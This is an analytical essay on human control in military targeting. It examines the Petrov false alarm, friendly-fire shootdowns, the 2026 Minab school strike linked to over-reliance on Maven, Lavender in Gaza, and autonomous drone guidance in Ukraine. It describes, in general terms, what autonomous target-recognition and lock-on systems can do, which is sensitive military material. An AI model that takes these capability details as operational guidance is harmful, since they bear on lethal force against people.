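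Extra time didn't help the Kabul team because they spent it interpreting everything Ahmadi did as the behaviour of a bomber. Software looking for a white Corolla might not have done better, since the car is extremely common in Kabul. A person who watched the video without knowing the team's theory might have seen an aid worker running errands. The strike is good evidence that careful people who are in no danger can make a terrible mistake together, but it doesn't show that a machine would have avoided it.

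### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported a malfunction, and no missiles arrived. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' sensors.

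Petrov said later that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. Engineers could easily have programmed a computer to wait for radar confirmation. They could also have programmed it to treat an attack by only five missiles as suspicious, but somebody would have had to think of that beforehand, whereas Petrov thought of it during the alarm.

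Analysts and officials disagree about how close the incident came to nuclear war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his job was to assess the warning and pass it on. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, considered it the closest the two countries had come to an accidental nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations has said that no single person could have started or prevented a war, because several systems had to confirm an attack. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, also doubts that this alarm could have led to a launch.

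Nobody can know what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had told them the attack was real. The sceptics are probably right that other safeguards remained, but tensions were high, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Petrov recognised the error, though his own account suggests that this depended partly on luck, because he thought another officer on the same shift might have reported an attack.

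### Three American jets over Kuwait

In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, according to Večernji list's *Tri američka aviona F-15 oborila kuvajtska protuzračna obrana*. The Congressional Research Service also lists all three as losses to friendly fire, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026).

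It isn't clear what kind of weapon hit the aircraft. The Egyptian news site El Balad relays a CBS News report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot them down. If so, the pilot may have made the immediate error, and automation may have played little part. If a ground battery fired, the cause could be closer to that of the Patriot shootings. No public inquiry has settled this or blamed AI, so the case shows only that allies still misidentify each other's aircraft under heavy attack.

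### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In March, the Pentagon announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*), and it appears not to have been released by early December.

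The public knows of the findings mainly from unnamed officials involved in the investigation, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They say American intelligence still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, but satellite images show walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

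Planners entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. According to the officials, some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They could therefore miss problems it didn't flag. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

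If the officials' account is accurate, investigators blame over-reliance on AI, along with old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. People supplied the false classification and approved the target, and the account doesn't suggest that software attacked the school on its own.

The time pressure on the planners came from an order for an overwhelming first strike, not from an enemy forcing them to decide in seconds. The building wasn't going to move, and the school had operated openly for years. The strike hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and was supposed to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Maven had shortened some of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Planners could have used the time saved to check the targets, but they seem to have needed it all to carry out the order.

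Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian protection teams, which the Biden administration had built up after the Kabul strike. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and the team did not review the school. If checking one target against recent images took half an hour, checking 1,000 would take ten people a little over six working days and one person about three months.

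The Los Angeles Times notes that a review might still have missed the school. But Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported within days of the strike that archived copies of the school's website placed it next to the compound. UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

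More software might also have saved the school, if it had searched for reasons to reject the target and someone had been free to act on what it found. NDTV reports that some targeting experts want automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already found some. Minab offers little support for taking people out of the decision, but it also doesn't show that armies should avoid AI in targeting.

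### Jeffrey Ding's argument about software

Most of these explanations concern people on duty at the time or their commanders. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that many military accidents stem partly from how armed forces acquired and developed their software, often years earlier. A military may fix its requirements at the start, leave a contractor to build the system, and get little feedback from the people who will use it until changes have become expensive. Flaws that a sailor might have spotted quickly can then remain when the system is used in combat. On this view, retraining or punishing operators after an accident leaves much of the cause uncorrected.

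The Vincennes fits this argument well. The captain's large displays showed the positions of ships and aircraft in two dimensions, and his team had to look at smaller readouts for an aircraft's altitude. After visiting a mock-up of the system with the defence secretary, Crowe wrote that even to their "inexperienced eyes" the captain seemed to need a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large display whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". This small change would have made the petty officer's false reports much easier to catch.

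The Patriot shootings also fit Ding's argument, since the Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon had long known about the identification problem. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators pointed to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The case partly supports Ding, though the training would have been a problem even with good equipment.

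His explanation is weaker for the Kabul strike, where the team had clear video but misunderstood it. It also risks fitting any accident, because someone can always think afterward of a warning light that designers should have added. A system with every such light would overwhelm its crew. A fair test would compare units that use the same software with different training, and units with the same training and different software. The accident reports don't provide that comparison.

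Still, if Ding is even partly right, replacing the operator would be a poor response to many accidents. The organisation that bought a confusing display would also buy the autonomous weapon, probably from similar contractors and by similar methods. Removing the operator would prevent misread displays, but faults in the sensors and classification rules would remain, and there would be one fewer chance to notice them.

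### What accident reports leave out

Accident records make operators look less reliable than they are, because an attack that an operator stops seldom leads to a report. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 mistaken attacks and its operators stop 980 of them. Inquiries into the other 20 will each find that a person failed to intervene. Someone who read only those 20 reports might conclude that human supervision is useless, although it prevented 98% of the mistaken attacks.

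The same problem can make machines look bad. There is no inquiry when an automatic system correctly ignores an airliner. A wrong decision to hold fire can also go unnoticed unless, as with the Stark, many people on the operator's own side die. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research which finds that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. Armies may therefore investigate mistaken attacks more thoroughly than wrongful failures to fire.

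Even where the number of accidents is known, the accident rate depends on what it is measured against. The Army Research Laboratory gives the Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 as 18% of engagements, which matches the two friendly jets and nine Iraqi missiles it shot down. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in that campaign, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 missions. Critics and defenders of the system can each cite the figure that suits them. (The Defense Science Board called the Patriot a "substantial success".) Neither figure shows whether people without the automation would have made fewer mistakes or stopped as many missiles.

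Secrecy further distorts the public record of near misses, which contains only those that governments disclosed or participants lived to describe. The Soviet Union never publicised Petrov's decision, and the world learned of it only in the 1990s, after the country had collapsed. Other officers may have stopped disasters that no one wrote about, and some false alarms may have come closer to war than his did.

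Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs, which lets safety researchers learn from mistakes that killed nobody. These reports don't reliably show how often near misses happen, because people choose what to report. An army could get better estimates by recording every proposal its targeting software makes, along with the operator's response, and then checking a random sample whether or not anything went wrong. If reviewers checked 2,000 proposals and found 40 mistaken ones, of which operators had stopped 30, the army could estimate that roughly 2% of the software's proposals are mistaken and that operators stop about three quarters of those. Reviewers would also have to establish what each target really was, which may be the hardest part during a war.

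## Autonomy and human control in the wars of 2020 to 2026

Someone who sees a drone hit a truck usually can't tell whether a person or software chose the truck. A pilot may have steered the drone all the way, picked the truck and let software fly the last kilometre, or sent the drone to a stretch of road programmed to hit any truck it found. Wreckage can show the type of drone but rarely which mode it was in. Usually only the army that launched the drone, and perhaps the company that made it, knows the mode, and both may have reasons to boast about the drone's autonomy or deny it.

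### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020, Turkey helped forces loyal to Libya's UN-recognised government drive back those of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition.

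The panel wrote "or", so its account is consistent with piloted drones having carried out every one of those attacks. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. That describes what the weapons could do, but doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 ever attacked a target this way in Libya. The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, and its firmest finding about the Kargu-2 is that Turkey violated the embargo by sending it to Libya.

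The press was less careful, though Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) did note that it wasn't clear whether the attack had killed anyone. The panel seemed to imply that it had but, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out, did not say so for certain. The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. A company accused of supplying the first killer robot has an obvious reason to deny it, but the denial could still be true.

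The evidence suggests only that a weapon which may have been able to find and attack people on its own was in Libya during the campaign. People still cite Libya as the first time a machine did this.

### How Ukraine's pilots lose their drones

Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies depend on first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot flies the drone into the target while watching live video from its camera. This requires a radio link, which a jammer can break by broadcasting a stronger signal on the same frequencies.

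Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers often disrupt its own drones too, and hills and buildings can block the drones' signals.

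A drone flying at 100 km per hour crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. Before that, the pilot may have had several minutes to find a tank, examine it and decide to attack. If the pilot then loses control just before the drone arrives, deciding faster wouldn't help, because the pilot has already decided to attack.

Speed matters more when the target is moving. According to CSIS, the signal can lag by two to three seconds, in which time a truck travelling at 60 km per hour moves 33 to 50 metres. The pilot can still decide whether to attack the truck, but can't steer accurately enough to hit it.

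The other pressure is a shortage of people. Russia has many more soldiers than Ukraine, and Bondar found wide agreement among Ukrainian officials that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat wherever possible. Unlike a consumer drone, an FPV drone doesn't stabilise itself, so pilots need long training, and they often work under fire. With software to help, people can learn to operate a drone in 30 minutes to a day.

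Ukraine is therefore in an arms race, but its reasons for automating differ somewhat from those theorists usually describe. It is automating parts of its drones because Russia jams them and has more soldiers, and it would have reason to do so even if every Russian drone had a pilot. A treaty that kept both sides' autonomous weapons out of the war would not remove those reasons.

### What terminal guidance takes over

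VGI-9, which manufacturers say is one of the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine, is an example of how pilots and software divide the work. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area and watches an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen. If jamming interrupts the flight, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is out of the jammed area. Once the pilot has seen and confirmed a target, they lock on to it, and the software steers the final approach. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

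A person has selected the target, so this isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions. But a pilot who has lost the link can't steer away at the last moment, as the F-15E officer did over Serbia. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away at 100 km per hour flies for another 36 seconds, and in that time the crew might climb out with their hands up, or the truck might stop beside an ambulance.

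Some companies also want to remove the pilot from target selection. ZIR, a Ukrainian firm, makes a kit about the size of a bar of soap that detects and locks on to targets from a kilometre away. CSIS lists infantry, tanks, artillery, civilian cars and minivans among the things it can identify. The company is working towards a drone that can search a set zone and attack what it finds. The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $50 to $100 and is testing automatic targeting. It plans to combine the two so that a pilot only has to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

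Soldiers in this war often drive civilian cars, so an army has a reason to want software that recognises these cars. But recognising a car doesn't reveal who is inside. A pilot might find out by watching where the car came from or who got into it, but a drone that arrives and attacks within a minute has little chance to do so.

### How often the drones hit

According to Bondar's best-known figure, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She also gives separate rates for ordinary missions and for very skilled pilots. The last column below is calculated from these rates.

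| | Missions that succeed | Drones needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| Most small FPV drones | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

The software raises the success rate about sixfold compared with ordinary missions, but only nearly doubles it compared with missions flown by highly skilled pilots. Much of the benefit therefore comes from replacing a skill that Ukraine can't teach fast enough, which fits the view that a shortage of pilots is driving automation as much as jamming is.

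The figures come from interviews, not a published trial. Several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but the companies sell this software and the military organisations want money to buy it. Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that Bondar used to advise Ukraine's government. But she doesn't simply promote the technology. She told Nover that "killer robots" had not yet reached the battlefield, and she argues in her paper that AI isn't developed enough for full autonomy.

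The rate also depends on which drones it counts. If half of the guided drones crash or lose their way before locking on, and 75% of the rest hit, only 37.5% of those launched succeed, which is about as good as a skilled pilot. Success is also defined fairly loosely, because operators expect the drone to hit within a "reasonable" radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. And the rate counts hits on whatever someone aimed at, whether or not it was a lawful target.

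*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded, however, that neither side had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. It quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision, the software that recognises and follows a target on video, for almost two years and called it "raw". It usually worked on fixed-wing drones that flew long distances, but the small quadcopters common at the front often failed to get close enough to use it. They had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognise anything 500 metres away. Bondar's sources, by contrast, claimed an average range of one kilometre in combat.

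A manufacturer's admission that its product disappoints is usually more believable than its praise, although this manufacturer might also have been asking for patience or investment. Russia had similar trouble. In footage from January 2024, one of its Lancet drones locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment.

The two accounts differ on how well the software works, but they are compatible on its overall importance, because terminal guidance could greatly improve the attacks that used it and still have little effect on the war. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of a total of nearly 2 million. If those drones succeeded 75% of the time and all the others 15%, the overall success rate would rise only from 15% to 15.3%.

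Production has grown since then. Russia made up to 2 million small drones in 2025 and was adding AI features to some of them, according to T2COM (2025), a US Army command that relays estimates from the Institute for the Study of War. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that both sides now field attack drones and interceptors that can lock on to a target and pursue it. But drone totals are weak evidence of autonomy without figures for how many drones have the software and how many use it in combat. A drone maker can count every aircraft with a suitable chip as an "AI drone", even if its pilot never turns the feature on.

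The same problem affects grand names such as the "Army of Robots" initiative, because an army can replace its infantry with robots and keep a person in charge of each one. In December 2024, for example, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely throughout.

### A cable instead of software

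Both armies also defeated jamming with fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control. The drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russia began using these drones in numbers in mid-2024, while machine vision was still unreliable, and by mid-2025 Ukraine was hurrying to catch up. T2COM reports that the Russian versions had a range of 50 km by the end of that year.

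The fibre cable solves the problem of jamming, but it adds weight and can snag or break, and every drone still needs a trained pilot for its whole flight. Terminal guidance helps with both jamming and the shortage of pilots, which may make it more attractive in the long run.

Still, the popularity of fibre-optic drones counts against the argument that armies must remove people or lose. Under some of the heaviest jamming in any war so far, both armies put a great deal of effort into keeping a person connected to the weapon, because it worked and not out of restraint. Competition in this case favoured the weapon with more human control, though the armies could change their minds if the software improves.

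### Claims of full autonomy

Some of the weapons in this war may already choose their own targets. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six and reportedly found, classified and selected targets without needing human approval to strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day. The Institute for the Study of War treats these launches as tests and thinks the drone's full effectiveness and autonomy remain unclear. As a Ukrainian, the expert has an interest in making the threat sound serious, though he may also have had wreckage to examine.

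In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that two years earlier Ukraine had used ten drones with no link to an operator and no video feed, which attacked everything they found in a particular area and killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers. Later in 2026 there were allegations that a fully autonomous Russian weapon had killed three people in Ukraine. Neither claim has been proven.

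Someone has probably tried this, since removing the wait for approval takes only a small software change. But the industry figure comes from a business that sells such drones, and if the weapons sent back no video, whoever counted the dead must have used another source. A few such attacks would also be consistent with reports from May 2026 that people still generally controlled drone operations.

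Long-range attacks fall somewhere in between. According to the headline of Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, Ukraine says that the drones used in the June 2025 attack found and struck the aircraft with AI after losing signal. Parked bombers are about the easiest targets for software because they are large, still and distinctive. The Lyutyi, a drone that has attacked many Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but its operators mostly handle the final approach. People spend far longer deciding on these attacks than the drone spends in the air, and one operator told CSIS that before a mission he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that sets out the target and the flight minute by minute.

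The speed argument is more relevant to air defence. Journalist Guillaume Ptak quotes Yaroslav Honshar, who works with drone units at the front, as saying that when an attack drone is heading for a city, the moral question is how to stop it in time. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* goes further, claiming that people are "reduced to observers" when Ukrainian interceptors chase Russian drones.

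That may be true of the last few seconds, but there is usually more time to decide whether to intercept. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia often sends against cities, flies at roughly 180 km per hour, so one that Ukrainian radar detects 30 km away takes about ten minutes to arrive. That is enough time for a person to approve one interception, though perhaps not 200 on the same night. Mistakenly shooting at an object in the sky is also less likely to kill anyone than mistakenly shooting at a car, particularly since Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022.

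### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised a different problem, because nobody claimed that the software fired weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the names were wrong.

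The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right and the sample was representative, around 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. At ten minutes a name, it would take more than 6,000 hours, which a few dozen analysts could complete within a month. The shorter review would therefore have been more a choice about priorities than a necessity. Checking that the target was a man would miss most of the mistakes that matter, such as confusing a militant with a civilian who has the same name.

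Kahn and colleagues doubt part of this account. They write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect", citing a later investigation by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They discuss this only in a footnote, and one of them, Michael Horowitz, is a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for autonomous weapons. The anonymous officers may have had their own motives, such as shifting the blame for what they had approved. Outsiders can't check either version against the army's records.

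The two versions differ less than they seem to. One of the officers told +972 that the number of names kept changing because it depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a militant. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict threshold produces 10,000 names, of which 500 are wrong, and that lowering it adds another 20,000, of which 4,000 are wrong. One decision by a commander would then increase the number of mistakes from 500 to 4,500, and reviewers would have to catch 89% of them to bring the number back to 500.

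The commanders reportedly also set a limit on how many civilians the army would accept killing along with a target. According to +972's sources, the limit for a junior militant was as high as 15 or 20 in the first weeks of the war. Even a list of militants with no mistakes wouldn't have protected the families of the men on it. If these accounts are roughly accurate, people made the most important decisions about who died, but they made them in advance and for many targets at once, which left the person at the screen little to decide.

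### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, which American planners used before the Minab strike, also leaves firing to people. It uses computer vision to find possible targets in images and passes them, with other intelligence, to the commanders who decide what to attack. In the war with Iran, the process reportedly took minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues consider such software key to how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

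Kahn and colleagues also repeat the claim that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people using Maven, performed about as well as the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which needed more than 2,000. This claim is often attached to the Iran war, but it describes work the corps did before 2026. They also say that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Going from 2,000 people to 20 is also a hundredfold reduction, so it isn't clear whether these are two separate reductions or the same one.

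Suppose a staff has to prepare 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift. With 2,000 people, it can spend 24 hours of work on each target. With 20 people, it can spend just over 14 minutes. Losing those hours does no harm if they were spent copying coordinates between systems. But some of the 2,000 people may have noticed mistakes while doing other work, even if checking wasn't formally their job. Comparing the speed and size of the two teams can't show how much of this informal checking the army lost.

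The public doesn't know how long people spent reviewing each target in Iran. "Minutes" describes how quickly information reached a commander, who could then have studied it for an hour or approved the strike at once. An average review time would also combine mobile missile launchers, which may justify a quick decision, with buildings such as the school in Minab, which don't.

### Have states kept people in the decision when it cost them?

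None of these wars is a clear case of a government refusing to use an autonomous weapon that worked, even though doing without it caused losses.

Ukraine comes closest, since it is fighting for survival against a larger army and CSIS found that decisions to attack remained "squarely in the human domain". But Bondar explains the absence of full autonomy mainly by the technology not being ready, and an army gives up little by refusing a weapon that doesn't work. Soldiers also have selfish reasons for caution. Euromaidan Press reports that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, are wary of autonomous weapons, especially if they might attack their own side. Terminal guidance gives Ukraine much of the benefit of automation while a person still picks the target, so Ukraine has not yet had to choose between human control and a large military advantage.

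Ukraine may soon have to choose whether to leave the decision to attack to humans. Valerii Borovyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, foresees swarms that carry out missions autonomously, according to War Room (2025). Officials told CSIS that Ukraine's long-term aim is to automate everything except the decision to attack. That exception becomes harder to keep if one operator supervises 50 drones. Ukraine's choice then will be much better evidence on whether arms races make autonomous weapons inevitable than anything it has done so far.

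Israel and the United States had far stronger air forces than their enemies, so a slower review of most fixed targets would probably have harmed them less than it would harm Ukraine. Yet if the reports are accurate, they cut the time for human judgement the most. They did so because they wanted to hit a great many targets quickly and the software made that possible, not because a rival with faster software forced them to. This undermines the idea that human control disappears mainly because of competition, but it also means that a treaty between rivals might not protect human control.

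### Did human review improve results?

Nobody outside these armies can say whether human judgement helped. Hit rates in Ukraine suggest that software steers a drone better than most pilots, at least once it has locked on to a target, but they don't show whether it would choose targets better. In Gaza and Iran, people approved attacks that killed civilians, but the public doesn't know how many bad proposals they rejected.

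Finding out whether human review helps in combat would require comparing the same force with and without it, and armies have little reason to arrange that. Commanders who already believe that review helps, or that it is useless, won't apply it to only half their attacks as an experiment. When armies introduce new software, they often change several other things at the same time. They may give it first to their best units or save it for the most valuable targets, while the enemy buys new jammers and builds new decoys. Any of these could change a unit's results, so the software may not be the reason they improved.

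Comparing different wars is an even weaker way to tell whether human approval of targets protects civilians. Ukraine mostly attacks soldiers and vehicles near a front line that many civilians have left, while Israel bombed a crowded territory that civilians could hardly leave. If Ukrainian drones kill fewer bystanders per attack, the difference may have nothing to do with who approved the target. Finding out who was killed is also hard when the attacker controls the video of the strike and the other side controls the place it hit.

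Ukraine might still be able to make a partial comparison from its existing records. After a VGI-9 drone locks on, the pilot can still correct its course if the link survives. If the army compared attacks on similar targets with and without a working link, it could estimate what those last seconds of human control contribute. The comparison would be imperfect, because the Russians put their jammers around what they most want to protect. It also wouldn't test the pilot's original choice of target, since a person made that choice in both groups.
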